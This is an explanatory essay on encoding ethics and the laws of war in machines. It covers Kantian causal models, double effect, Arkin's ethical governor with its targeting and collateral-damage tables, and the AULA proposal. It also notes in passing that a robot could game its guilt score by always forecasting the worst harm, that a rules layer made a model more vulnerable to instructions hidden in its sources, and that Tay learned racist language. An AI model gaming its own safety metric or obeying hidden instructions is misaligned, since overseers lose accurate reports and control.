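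Bentzen and Lindner's models test whether a person benefits, not whether he consents. They allow Bob to amputate his own leg to survive, because the amputation harms him but the goal benefits him. They would also allow a surgeon to take off Bob's leg against his will to save his life. Kant wrote of false promises that the lender "cannot possibly agree" to the borrower's way of treating him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* describes several ways to turn that remark into a test, such as whether the other person could consent or could share the agent's end. A benefit test is easier to write down than these, but it tests something different.

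The models run in a Python library called HERA, short for Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agent. A user types the parts of the model into a file and asks whether a given principle permits the action. For a man who kills himself to escape pain, HERA reports that he treats himself as a means and not as an end, and that the act is impermissible. A human has to build the causal model beforehand, and *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) notes that the machine cannot revise it when circumstances change.

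### Double effect

The two readings give different verdicts on the trolley problem, where pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people to one. Bentzen and Lindner report that pulling the lever is permissible under Reading 1 but not under Reading 2, and that doing nothing is permissible under both. Under Reading 1, the one person's death is not a means, because the five would still be safe if that person survived.

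This distinction between means and side effects is central to the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers trace to Thomas Aquinas's defence of killing in self-defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives two traditional versions, each with four conditions. An act with a good and a bad effect is permissible if:

1. the act is good or neutral in itself;
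2. the agent intends the good effect and not the bad one;
3. the bad effect is not the means to the good one;
4. the good effect is important enough to justify allowing the bad one.

The standard illustration is a pair of bombers. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will, while a tactical bomber, like the drone over the factory, attacks a military target and foresees that civilians nearby will die. Under the doctrine, the first act is wrong and the second may be permissible, even if both kill the same number of civilians.

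Reading 1 resembles the third condition but has nothing like the fourth. As long as the patients' injuries play no part in ending the war, Reading 1 permits the strike whether it injures six patients or six hundred. Reading 2 does not have this gap, but it also prohibits the drone from causing one minor injury to a person who does not benefit from any of the drone's goals.

Other programs encode the doctrine of double effect itself. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes Juno, a new implementation of HERA, which requires that an action's total utility not be negative and that no bad consequence cause a good one. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord require the net benefit to exceed a threshold that someone has to set. To test whether a harm is a means, their program removes every statement that mentions the people or things involved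 in the harm, then checks whether the good effect still follows. If it does, the program classifies the harm as a side effect.

For the strike, deleting every statement about the patients still leaves the factory destroyed and the war shortened, so their injuries are a side effect. But if a programmer recorded the harm as "bomb 7 injures the patients", the deletion would also remove bomb 7, the factory would survive, and the injuries would count as a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give a similar example with a bat and a window and call their definition "far from perfect".

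Even a strike that meets all four conditions may be wrong. The political theorist Michael Walzer argued that soldiers must also accept extra risk, or give up some advantage, to reduce the harm they foresee. Arkin's governor includes this requirement under the name "double intention". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in their stories about tactical bombers, philosophers never mention a duty to warn civilians or move them away, although customary IHL requires attackers to give effective warning unless circumstances do not permit it.

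### The strike under each reading

Nobody has published a model of the factory strike in Bentzen and Lindner's format, but one is easy to write by hand. In this model, the drone's bombing ruins the factory, and it also injures the patients if the hospital is occupied. Ruining the factory brings the war to an early end, which is the only goal. The table lists the verdicts for this model and some variations.

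| Strike | What the modeller lists | Reading 1 | Reading 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the factory | The injuries affect the patients; peace does not benefit them | Permitted | Forbidden |
| On the factory | The bombing itself affects the patients; peace does not benefit them | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| On the factory | Either of the above, but peace benefits the patients | Permitted | Permitted |
| On the hospital, to break the enemy's will | The injuries affect the patients; peace does not benefit them | Forbidden | Forbidden |
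| On the hospital, to break the enemy's will | The injuries affect the patients; peace benefits them | Permitted | Permitted |

The first two rows describe the same bomb and injuries. In the first, the harm belongs to a separate event that does nothing to end the war, while in the second it belongs to the bombing, which helps end the war, so the patients become a means. Bentzen and Lindner use both styles in their examples. Their false promise harms Alice through the act of borrowing, while their trolley harms the person on the side track through a separate consequence. If they had listed pulling the lever as something that affects him, Reading 1 would have forbidden pulling it.

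The last row is the most damaging result for the definitions. A terror bomber injures patients to end the war, and the model permits it because the injured patients will enjoy the peace. The case has the same formal structure as the amputation, since the same person is harmed now and benefits later. The argument does not extend to patients whom the bomb kills, because Bentzen and Lindner hold that a goal cannot benefit someone who no longer exists. But a Kantian test should not approve of maiming patients on the ground that they will later benefit from the peace.

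The definitions are too strict about enemy soldiers. If the drone's goal is a soldier's death, that goal affects him negatively, so the attack cannot treat him as an end. IHL allows attacks on combatants, but a weapon bound by this version of the Formula of Humanity could hardly make one. Bentzen and Lindner see a similar difficulty with self-defence, where a person fending off a murderer must also aim to keep the murderer out of jail.

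### What it means to be "affected"

*Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, the paper in which Olson set out FULL, objects that Bentzen and Lindner's system rests on an "informal and subjective notion of affect". The table supports that criticism. The logic does not determine whether peace benefits the patients, or whether the minus sign belongs on the bombing or on the shrapnel wounds. A programmer could adopt a rule that harms always attach to the latest event in the chain, but the dispute would then be over how finely to divide events.

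Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Suppose there are workers inside the factory. If the modeller writes one event, "the factory collapses on the workers", that event both harms them and helps to end the war, so they count as a means under Reading 1. If the modeller instead writes two events, "the factory collapses" and "the workers die", their deaths are a side effect. The philosopher Warren Quinn proposed asking instead whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because doing so serves its purpose. The drone would probably pass this test, because its purpose requires the building to fall but does not require the workers to be inside. Someone would still have to specify that purpose for the program.

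The model also counts only effects that the agent knows about, so a drone whose software had no record of the hospital would treat nobody in it as a means. This is reasonable for a person who could not have known, but it gives designers no reason to find out. If two drones hit the factory together and either bomb alone would have injured the patients, the model's simple definition of causation counts neither bomb as a cause, because the other would have injured them anyway. Bentzen and Lindner acknowledge this kind of problem and point to more sophisticated definitions of causation.

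They add a separate principle for Kant's imperfect duties, also called wide duties. Among the permissible actions, the agent must choose one whose goals benefit the most people. In their example, Bob can rescue Alice from drowning or refrain. Both actions are permissible under either reading, but rescuing her has a goal that benefits someone, so he must do it.

The permission to refrain depends on how the causal equation is written. In the model, Alice drowns if there is an accident and Bob does not rescue her. To test whether refraining causes her death, the computer sets "refrain" to false and changes nothing else. "Rescue" is still false, so she drowns anyway. If the equation instead had Alice drown when there is an accident and Bob refrains, refraining would be a cause, and Reading 2 would forbid it. The two versions mean the same thing, since Bob must do exactly one of two things, rescue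 her or refrain.

The extra principle has an alarming result for the drone under Reading 1, which permits both bombing the factory and holding fire. If holding fire has no goal that benefits anyone, while peace benefits thousands, the drone must bomb. Kant's imperfect duties leave a person some latitude, but this version allows a choice only when there is a tie. It also counts only the people whom the goals benefit, not the injured patients. Bentzen and Lindner mention a possible second condition, to prevent harm to as many people as possible, but do not include it. They also admit that they cannot capture Kant's duty to develop one's talents.

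### Principles in logic, facts from data

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, try to separate the moral part of the problem from the factual part. They start with an "action plan", an action and the agent's reasons for it. Moral theory supplies a "test proposition" that has to be true if the plan is ethical. Machine learning, surveys or other observation then establish whether the proposition is true. They want the machine to learn facts from people without also learning their prejudices, unlike Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned racist language from Twitter users.

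Their notation comes from modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. P(*S*) means that *S* is physically possible, ◇*S* means that the agent can rationally believe *S*, and □*S* means that rationality requires the agent to believe *S*. Their first principle is a version of the universal law test. An ambulance driver who uses the siren on every trip fails this test if the data show that other drivers would stop giving way once every ambulance did the same.

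The second principle, respect for autonomy, does the work that the Formula of Humanity does for Bentzen and Lindner. Suppose one agent plans to do A for reasons C, and another plans to do A′ for reasons C′. The first plan is consistent with the second if:

◇P(A ∧ A′) ∨ ¬□P(C ∧ C′)

That is, the agent can rationally believe either that both actions could happen or that the two sets of reasons could not apply at once. For example, you plan to cross the road if no car is coming, and I pull you back because you haven't seen one coming. I have stopped you from crossing but not interfered with your plan, which never included crossing in front of a car. Interfering with an unethical plan does not count as a violation either, so self-defence is easier to justify here than in HERA.

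In their driving example, a pedestrian dashes in front of a car while another driver follows close behind. Failing to brake would violate the pedestrian's autonomy, because the driver cannot believe that the pedestrian would escape. Braking does not violate the other driver's autonomy, because the cars might not collide, even if they probably will.

That standard is very lenient toward the strike. A serious injury would ruin any patient's plans, but the shrapnel will only probably hit someone, so the commander can believe that everyone might escape. Kim and colleagues add a joint version of the principle for cases like a bomb thrown into a crowd, where someone is certain to suffer but nobody knows who. This version would forbid the strike if injuries were certain. At a 90% chance of injuries, the strike seems to pass, and the risk to the patients then counts only under a third principle,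 which requires the agent to choose the plan with the highest expected utility among those that pass the first two. All of this holds whether the injuries are a means or a side effect.

The proposal is a sketch, not a working system. An earlier version by Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, did not analyse "interference" and relied on the human programmer to apply the principles. The 2021 paper replaces interference with the formula above, but borrows the logical notation without giving it a formal semantics.

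### McDonald's reply

McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, argues that the autonomy principle forbids too much and that the three principles together permit too much. If two guests at a party both want the last slice of brie, the one who takes it ruins the other's plan, which the autonomy principle forbids, but does nothing wrong. McDonald also imagines a society where everyone agrees that self-driving cars may veer into a smaller group of pedestrians to save a larger number of passengers. This policy satisfies all three principles, but McDonald thinks it wrongly treats the pedestrians as mere means.

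McDonald would put the Formula of Humanity at the centre, but doubts that a machine could apply it. Philosophers disagree about what makes someone a person, and McDonald thinks that recognising persons and telling use from mere use both take "ethical insight". If so, a neural network cannot classify somebody as being used, as a matter of fact, and leave the ethical judgement to the logic.

The veering case supports this in a way McDonald may not have intended. Unless the car needs the pedestrians to cushion the crash, their deaths do not help save the passengers, because swerving would work just as well on an empty pavement. On Reading 1, the deaths are therefore a side effect, and only something like Reading 2 supports McDonald's verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an account of "using" people on which a pilot who bombs enemy combatants, foreseeing harm to bystanders,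 does not use the bystanders. It also notes that, for Kant, avoiding mere use is not enough, because a person can fail to treat others as ends without using them. McDonald could therefore condemn the policy without claiming that it treats the pedestrians as means.

Experiments also suggest that people mix moral judgement into the supposedly factual question. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the effect with a man who diverts a trolley onto a worker to save a rare wildflower. Someone may say that he intended the worker's death, yet call the same death a side effect when he diverts the trolley to save five people. A network trained on such labels would learn moral opinions as if they were facts, which is what Kim and colleagues wanted to prevent. A formal test like Reading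 1 has an advantage here because it classifies both deaths the same way.

McDonald's doubts about what machines can recognise look weaker now than they did in 2022. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) generated 400 test items from 50 scenarios and tested people and two language models, GPT-4 and Claude-2, on some of them. Both groups rated harm as less permissible, and more intended, when it was a necessary means than when it was a side effect. But the researchers built the stories from causal graphs, so the models did not have to build a causal account from scratch, which is the step that gives the formal systems trouble.

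A model can also reach the same verdict as a means test for a different reason. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments* (2026), five leading models all rated it permissible to divert the trolley from five workers to one, which is also the verdict under Reading 1. But all five labelled their reasoning utilitarian, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's explanation was that pulling the lever meant a net reduction in suffering and death.

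## How does a weapon with the laws of war built in decide whether to fire?

Ronald Arkin's ethical governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon's controls, and it allows an attack only if four conditions hold. The software's certainty about the target must be high enough, no coded prohibition may apply, the mission's orders must require the attack, and a search must find a way to carry it out with acceptable civilian harm. The prohibitions are hard constraints, but the search weighs civilian harm against the importance of the target. The governor does not test maxims or sort harms into means and side effects. In one of the two simulations that Arkin's team described step by step, it approved a bomb that might kill the people in a taxi.

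Arkin built the prototype with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan under his Army grant. His final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), described the aim as an artificial "conscience" for a robot. The name "governor" comes from the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) calls it largely a "bolt-on" component because it does not depend on how the rest of the robot works. In the simulations, the rest of the robot proposed to attack every enemy it identified, so only the governor could stop it from firing.

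### From sensor data to true or false

Each time the robot proposes an attack, the governor first converts information from the robot's sensors, the mission file and any outside intelligence into statements that are either true or false. Typical statements are "target within kill zone" (the area where the mission allows attacks), "target is a muster" (a gathering of soldiers) and "target in proximity of a cultural landmark".

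One statement, "target is discriminated", means that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. The robot's perception software gives each possible target a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a certainty value λ. Before the mission, people set a threshold τ for each class. If the threshold for combatants is 0.95 and a figure on a road scores 0.93, the governor will not allow an attack, but the robot may move to get a better view. Arkin's team did not specify how to calculate λ, saying only that the method would probably use probabilities.

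The published algorithm does not use λ after this step, so it treats a target with a λ of 0.95 exactly like one with a λ of 0.999, even though a threshold of 0.95 would let some mistaken targets through.

### A coded rule

The governor stores its rules as records with several fields. This is the one that protects cultural landmarks:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
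| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | Forbids attacks on cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art and science |
| Activity | Active |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

The descriptions let an operator see why the governor blocked an attack, but the program evaluates the logical form, which differs. The description forbids attacks on cultural property, while the logical form forbids attacks on any identified target near a cultural landmark, even with a weapon that would leave the landmark untouched. The coded rule gives a definite answer because whoever prepared the map already decided how near is too near and which places count. The simulation counts a cemetery as a cultural landmark, for example, although it is not a building and the treaties may or may not protect it.

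The weapon stores rules from the laws of war in long-term memory, and changing them requires two-key permission. Its short-term memory holds the rules of engagement, the orders for when forces may or must use force on a particular mission.

The program uses ordinary logic instead of deontic logic. Arkin and colleagues thought this was enough because the laws of war and the rules of engagement state fairly clearly what they require and forbid. "Prohibition" and "obligation" are therefore just labels on two lists of rules. If a rule on each list applies to the same attack, the program follows the prohibition because it checks that list first, and it does not register a contradiction.

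### The order of the checks

The governor considers an attack only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists and somebody has assumed responsibility. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Check that λ reaches the threshold. If not, hold fire.
2. Check every active prohibition. If even one is true, hold fire, report the reason and replan. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, ask friendly forces to take a prisoner.
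3. Check the active obligations. If none is true, hold fire and continue the mission.
4. Search for a weapon and a release position that keep civilian harm acceptable. If the search fails, hold fire.
5. Release the weapon.

In symbols, with prohibitions F₁ to F*ₘ* and obligations O₁ to O*ₙ*, the governor permits fire only if

λ ≥ τ, and ¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ F*ₘ*), and (O₁ ∨ … ∨ O*ₙ*), and the search succeeds.

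If the designers forget an obligation, the robot holds fire in a case where they wanted it to shoot. But nothing in the second step stops an attack if they forget the prohibition against it, so the design still depends on a complete list of what the robot must never do.

The third step also removes a commander's freedom under IHL to let a lawful target go. The governor has no category for attacks that are permitted but optional, so it blocks a lawful attack that no order requires and allows a required attack that passes the other checks. Whoever writes the rules of engagement makes that choice in advance.

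An operator can still override the prohibitions. Each rule has a switch that makes it active or inactive, partly for this purpose. Arkin's robot can refuse an order, but its operator can overrule it, so the constraints are hard only for the machine. In the online opinion survey from Arkin's project, 59% of participants thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it found unethical. The typical participant was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties.

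### The search for an acceptable strike

In the fourth step, the governor applies its version of proportionality. The search begins with the weapon most effective against the target. For each release position that would destroy the target, the program checks the prohibitions again and discards the position if it breaks one. It then estimates the "carnage" each remaining position would cause, including structural damage and casualties among noncombatants, combatants and friendly forces, and keeps the position with the least.

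Next, the program looks up whether that much harm is acceptable for a target of this importance. If so, the search ends. If not, or if every position breaks a rule, the program tries the next most effective weapon. It reports failure when it runs out of weapons.

The main algorithm as first printed went straight from this search to "Engage Target", with no branch for a failed search, although the team explained in the text that the governor would block the attack if the search failed. Arkin and colleagues added the missing check in a later published version.

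The team gave these figures for attacks on a convoy of two to four vehicles. The Hellfire is a missile and the GBU-12 is a 500-pound guided bomb.

| Weapon | Chance of neutralising the convoy | Combatant casualty radius | Noncombatant casualty radius | Structural damage radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

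The noncombatant radius is twice the combatant radius, presumably as a safety margin, since a blast injures both alike.

A second table sets the acceptable harm. Military necessity runs from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| 2 | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| 3 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
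| 4 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| 5 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Arkin's team described the weapon figures as hypothetical and the values in the second table as "purely hypothetical", so it would be unfair to read them as a proposal for real wars. But the second table's form matters whatever the values. It doesn't specify how many deaths turn "low" into "medium", so somebody would have to supply that number. The bottom row is also a concern because it allows any amount of civilian harm at necessity 5, which leaves the prohibitions as the only protection when the target is most important.

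### A funeral and a convoy

Both simulations ran in MissionLab, the laboratory's own software for planning and simulating robot missions. An unmanned aircraft with four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs flies a set route through two kill zones, looking for enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks. One zone contains a cemetery, and the other contains a hospital and an apartment building.

In the first simulation, loosely modelled on a real event, the aircraft finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in the cemetery. It identifies them with confidence and proposes to attack. The conditions "target is discriminated" and "target in proximity of a cultural landmark" are both true, so the prohibition applies. The governor blocks the attack before searching for a suitable weapon, and passes on the reason so that the human commander can learn it.

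In the second simulation, the aircraft finds an enemy convoy with the hospital close by to the west, the crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The order "Enemy convoys must be engaged" applies, and nothing prohibits attacking the convoy itself, so the governor searches for a release position for the GBU-12. It rejects a position where the bomb would damage the hospital, because the laws of war forbid that, and positions where it would damage the apartment building, because the target isn't important enough to justify the damage. It chooses a position that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi.

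In one simulation, no weapon may be used against soldiers near the cemetery, while in the other, being near the hospital only limits where the bomb may land. Both rules are clear enough for a program to follow, but oddly, they protect soldiers more near a cemetery than near a hospital. The difference comes from how the team wrote the rules, since the program would have accepted the same kind of proximity test for both.

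The program accepted the risk to the taxi because the team had set the mission's military necessity at 2. The team called this relatively low, though it later described the convoy's military necessity as moderate. At level 2 the table allows low collateral damage, so the program must have classed the possible deaths in the taxi as low. At level 1 it would have rejected the GBU-12, since no release position removed the risk to civilians, and moved on to the Hellfire.

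At level 2 the program never tried the Hellfire, because the search stops at the first acceptable weapon. According to the weapon table, a Hellfire would have threatened the taxi only if it landed within about 20 feet of it. One missile has a 20% chance of neutralising the convoy, but four would have a 59% chance if their results were independent (1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59). A commander might still prefer the bomb's 90% chance, but the program does not compare the two options. It finds the least harmful position for the most effective acceptable weapon, which may not be the least harmful way to attack. This falls short of Walzer's "double intention", which is supposed to guide this step.

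### A calculation inside the constraints

Arkin's team said that the program estimates carnage "in a utilitarian manner". The governor therefore makes a utilitarian calculation within hard constraints. The constraints protect the hospital from structural damage at any level of military necessity. Only the calculation protects the apartment building and the taxi, and a sufficiently important target would outweigh both.

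Arkin and colleagues write that the governor ensures respect for the "fundamental deontological rights of civilian lives and property". It does this for the property on the list of prohibitions, but it is hard to see what right this design gives the people in the taxi. No prohibition covers their deaths, which the program treats only as an amount of harm to minimise.

The drone over the weapons factory shows how the two layers work together. Suppose its orders require attacks on weapons factories, and it plans to drop a GBU-12 at a point 400 feet from the hospital. The hospital is within the 500-foot radius for structural damage, so the governor rejects that release position at every level of necessity. In this case, the coded rule is stricter than IHL.

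Now suppose the hospital is 700 feet away. That is outside the radius for structural damage, so the prohibition no longer applies, but the patients are within the 2,000-foot radius for noncombatant casualties. If the program rates the expected harm as medium, it rejects the bomb at levels 1 and 2 and accepts it at levels 3, 4 and 5.

The prohibition has a clear boundary, and nobody has to argue about it while the drone is in the air. The proportionality table also gives a definite answer, but it only moves the argument earlier, to when someone fills in the table. People who disagree about whether six injured patients are "excessive" will have the same disagreement then about whether six injuries are "low" or "medium" and whether the factory is a 2 or a 3.

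### What the simulations could not show

The simulations show that the program applies its rules in the right order when it has correct information, but they provide little evidence of how it would perform in a war. The team assumed accurate target identification, which Arkin and colleagues acknowledged was "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". They expected robots to surpass people eventually because of better sensors, faster processing and data from many vantage points.

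Two simulated cases cannot establish an error rate. The people who wrote the rules also chose the cases, and no human soldiers faced the same situations for comparison. Arkin and colleagues mention further scenarios in Arkin's 2009 book, but these also ran in the simulator. Arkin's larger hypothesis that robots could behave more humanely than soldiers therefore remained untested.

*In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, an article sympathetic to Arkin, compares the cemetery case with the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015. It argues that a drone of Arkin's design "simply would not have fired at the hospital", though a human could have overridden it. This is plausible if the drone had the hospital's coordinates or could recognise a red cross on the roof. The cemetery simulation supports only the claim that the drone would hold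 fire once it had such information, because the program was given the information about the landmark.

The article is right that the difficulty of recognition depends on the weapon's job. A missile that only has to tell tanks from passenger cars within a set area needs far less recognition ability than a robot sentry at a checkpoint. Arkin's design looks most credible for jobs like the missile's, where the robot can match shapes or read coordinates. But its branch for surrendered or wounded soldiers requires the robot to recognise surrender and injury, which is much closer to the sentry's job.

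### Guilt and responsibility

Arkin's team added two more components. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes the "responsibility advisor", which is meant to make clear to operators before a mission who will bear responsibility for sending the robot out. After an attack, the "ethical adaptor" restricts the robot's weapons if the harm was worse than the governor had forecast.

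The adaptor does this with a number that the team calls guilt. They are explicit that the robot feels nothing. After each attack, the robot compares the actual damage with the forecast, using its sensors and reports from people on the ground. If the damage exceeds the forecast by more than a set margin, the program adds to its guilt score using these weights:

| Harm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Each friendly casualty | ∞ |
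| Each noncombatant casualty | 1 |
| Each noncombatant casualty beyond what military necessity allows | 50 |
| Structural damage beyond what military necessity allows | 25 |

It multiplies the total by 1 for a mission of low necessity, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. In the demonstration, a robot helicopter on a mission of medium necessity drops a guided bomb, having forecast no civilian harm. The bomb kills two noncombatants and badly damages a building. The program treats this as an underestimate of one step for each kind of harm:

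0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

That is enough to disable the bombs, the most destructive weapons, for the rest of the mission. The helicopter attacks a second target with a Hellfire and again harms more civilians than forecast, which raises its guilt to the maximum of 100. All its weapons then shut down until an operator overrides the block or a review takes place after the mission. Guilt never falls during a mission unless an operator intervenes, so repeated bad forecasts can only make the robot less dangerous. The team assigned the weights arbitrarily and called them placeholders.

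The adaptor's guilt score depends more on whether harm exceeds the forecast than on the harm itself. If the aircraft in the convoy simulation killed the people in the taxi exactly as forecast, its score would not rise. A robot could therefore avoid guilt by always forecasting the worst. At low levels of military necessity, such forecasts would lead the governor to block the robot's attacks, but at level 5 they would not, because the governor's table permits any amount of harm.

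In Arkin's survey, 49% of participants thought guilt would be beneficial in a military robot, 59% thought sympathy would be, and 75% were against anger. Arkin's team had no usable model of compassion, but they argued that a robot that obeyed the laws of war would in effect show compassion, because those laws already require care for civilians and the wounded.

### What became of the design

Arkin reported in September 2009 that the project had met all its goals, with prototypes of the governor, adaptor and responsibility advisor running in MissionLab. The report does not mention any use on a real weapon. Arkin had concluded in 2007 that the first steps in his design were "very preliminary and subject to major revision", a line the security writer Bruce Schneier quoted in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008).

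Arkin and his colleagues later suggested that the same components could work in homes and hospitals. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* calls parts of the architecture dated but keeps the main idea, that a robot should have to outperform the average soldier but need not be perfect. It would supplement the coded rules with neural networks that learn moral habits, roughly as children do. Arkin objected that people could not reliably predict such a robot's behaviour and that the robot could not reconstruct a justification for its choices. The article replies that people are unpredictable too, and that their justifications are often rationalisations. That may be true, but the cemetery rule has a practical advantage over a learned habit, because anyone can read it and see that it covers more than its description suggests.

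### AULA, a proposal from 2026

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes another way to build law into machines, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). It is mainly for AI agents that trade, sign contracts and handle data, but it also covers military systems. Each AI system has an entry in a legal registry that ties it to a responsible person or organisation. Documents called smart legal instruments set out what the system may do. They are written in ordinary legal language, with code alongside the parts that code can express.

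A component called the legal interlock checks each proposed act against these documents before the system acts, much as Arkin's governor does. It can return four verdicts:

- "Allow" lets the act go ahead.
- "Deny" blocks it.
- "Escalate" sends the decision to a responsible person.
- "Forward" sends it to a central server that holds information the interlock lacks.

Machine learning may make the system more cautious by denying an act or requiring further approval, but it can never change a "deny" to an "allow".

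For a military system, the documents include the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and the mission plan. The plan can require separate approval from a commander and a legal officer before certain kinds of attack. It also limits the aircraft's authority to a set area, time and type of target. A dedicated chip in the aircraft applies the most urgent rules even without a radio link.

| | Ethical governor | AULA |
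|---|---|---|
| Possible results | Fire or hold fire | Allow, deny, escalate or forward |
| Who judges proportionality | The program, using a table | The commander and the legal officer |
| What happens if the rules leave out something important | Holds fire if an obligation is missing, but not if a prohibition is | May allow the act, unless a rule sends it to a person |
| Evidence so far | Simulated attacks | Simulations in progress |

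The most important difference is that Blycha and colleagues leave judgements of proportionality, as well as distinction, to people, and allow software only to inform those judgements. This avoids the weakest part of Arkin's design, a made-up table that sets how much harm is excessive, but it also means that AULA does not encode the hardest part of the law.

Leaving the judgement to people is difficult when the drone is out of contact. Blycha and colleagues call their approach judgement "written in advance", and compare it to an investor setting the prices at which to buy and sell shares. But the investor needs to know only the price, while a commander who approves the strike on the factory in the morning does not know how many patients will be in the hospital that afternoon. If the radio link fails, the chip can still enforce the plan's limits, but only using the last information it received.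 A plan that required fresh approval would keep the drone from attacking until the link returned. This would be safer for the patients, but it would remove much of the reason for sending an autonomous weapon.

Blycha and colleagues also acknowledge that badly drafted documents can do more harm than good, and that a rule cannot restrict something its author forgot to mention. In their example, an AI agent could obey a price ceiling and a list of approved trading partners and still mislead customers. A mission plan that named the factory and a time window but omitted the hospital would have the same kind of gap.

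AULA is undergoing simulations on a supercomputer, and the team has yet to publish the results. The nearest completed test the team cites is of a different system. Ben Kereopa-Yorke and Rodrigo Praino put a layer of fixed rules around four AI models that answered questions for the public sector, and the layer improved all four across about 12,600 scored responses. Related work found that such a layer could also make a model more vulnerable to instructions hidden in its sources if the layer treated every source as authoritative. AULA's worked military example is an unarmed search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, and the team has reserved lethal weapons for a later paper.

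## Which rules of war can be written as code, and which need judgement?

A program can check a bomb against a list of banned weapons, and it can keep attacks a set distance from every hospital on a map. It cannot look up whether civilian harm would be "excessive", because no treaty gives a number. Most rules of war combine a part that a program could check with an exception or a qualifying word that somebody has to judge. Arkin's governor reduced several of these mixed rules to simple tests, which are stricter than the law in some places and looser in others.

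Most of the relevant rules are in *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The United States is not a party to it, but Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) write in *Out of the Loop* that most of its rules on the conduct of hostilities reflect customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty.

### Short lists and open exceptions

Bans on particular weapons are the easiest rules to encode. International law prohibits biological weapons, even against enemy soldiers, and weapons designed to injure with fragments that X-rays cannot detect. A program could check a bomb's type against a list of banned weapons, though lawyers should have done so long before, since Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to review new weapons. The Protocol also bans weapons that cause "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", which a program cannot check against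 a list. Schmitt and Thurnher take this to mean suffering that serves no military purpose, so a reviewer has to decide what the purpose is and whether the suffering serves it.

Article 56 seems even easier to write as code, but part of it still needs judgement. It protects dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, even when they are military objectives, if an attack could release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses. A map could show all of these sites. But a nuclear power station loses this protection if it supplies electricity in "regular, significant and direct support" of military operations and attacking it is the only feasible way to end that support. Deciding how much support is significant requires judgement.

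The rule on hospitals has the same structure. The governor's version follows Article 18 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, under which civilian hospitals may "in no circumstances" be the object of attack. Under Article 19, however, a hospital loses its protection if the enemy uses it for harmful acts outside its humanitarian duties, but only after the enemy has ignored a warning, which must include a reasonable time limit where appropriate. Software could record the warning and track the time limit, but someone would have to decide whether, say, a radio mast on the roof counted as a harmful act. The governor's published rule leaves out this exception, which makes it safer for patients but would also protect a gunman firing from a ward.

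Article 53 prohibits hostile acts "directed against" monuments, works of art and places of worship that form part of the heritage of peoples. It leaves in place the 1954 Hague Convention, which lets a state waive its duty when military necessity "imperatively" requires it. The governor instead blocks any attack on a target near a landmark. In the cemetery simulation, the aircraft was aiming at soldiers, not graves, and an ordinary cemetery would probably not count as the heritage of a people. The Protocol's separate rule on graves mainly covers people who died in detention or because of an occupation, and foreigners killed in the fighting. A human commander would probably have had to consider the civilian mourners under proportionality, but the governor blocked the attack before assessing that.

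Programmers can always make a legal rule clear by deleting its exceptions, as Arkin's team did with hospitals and landmarks, but the resulting constraint is stricter than the law.

### People whose status can change

Article 41 protects anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender" or is too wounded or sick to defend himself, as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. Critics of autonomous weapons often argue that a machine cannot read intentions. Wood (2026) replies in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that it doesn't have to, because the person surrendering must make the intention clear. Soldiers drop their weapons and raise their hands, ships lower their flags, and aircraft waggle their wings. Wood says that machines can recognise such patterns reliably and that some platforms already do.

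That answer works well for surrender but less well for the wounded. A soldier who has lost consciousness is no longer a lawful target, but one who has lost a leg and keeps shooting still is. Article 41 also protects anyone the attacker should have recognised as out of the fight "in the circumstances". Wood compares infantry clearing a trench, who can hear a man screaming, with a helicopter crew who cannot, so the infantry must meet a higher standard. This seems to reward designers who give a weapon poor sensors, because it can then be expected to recognise less. Wood replies that poor sensors also limit where a commander may lawfully send the weapon.

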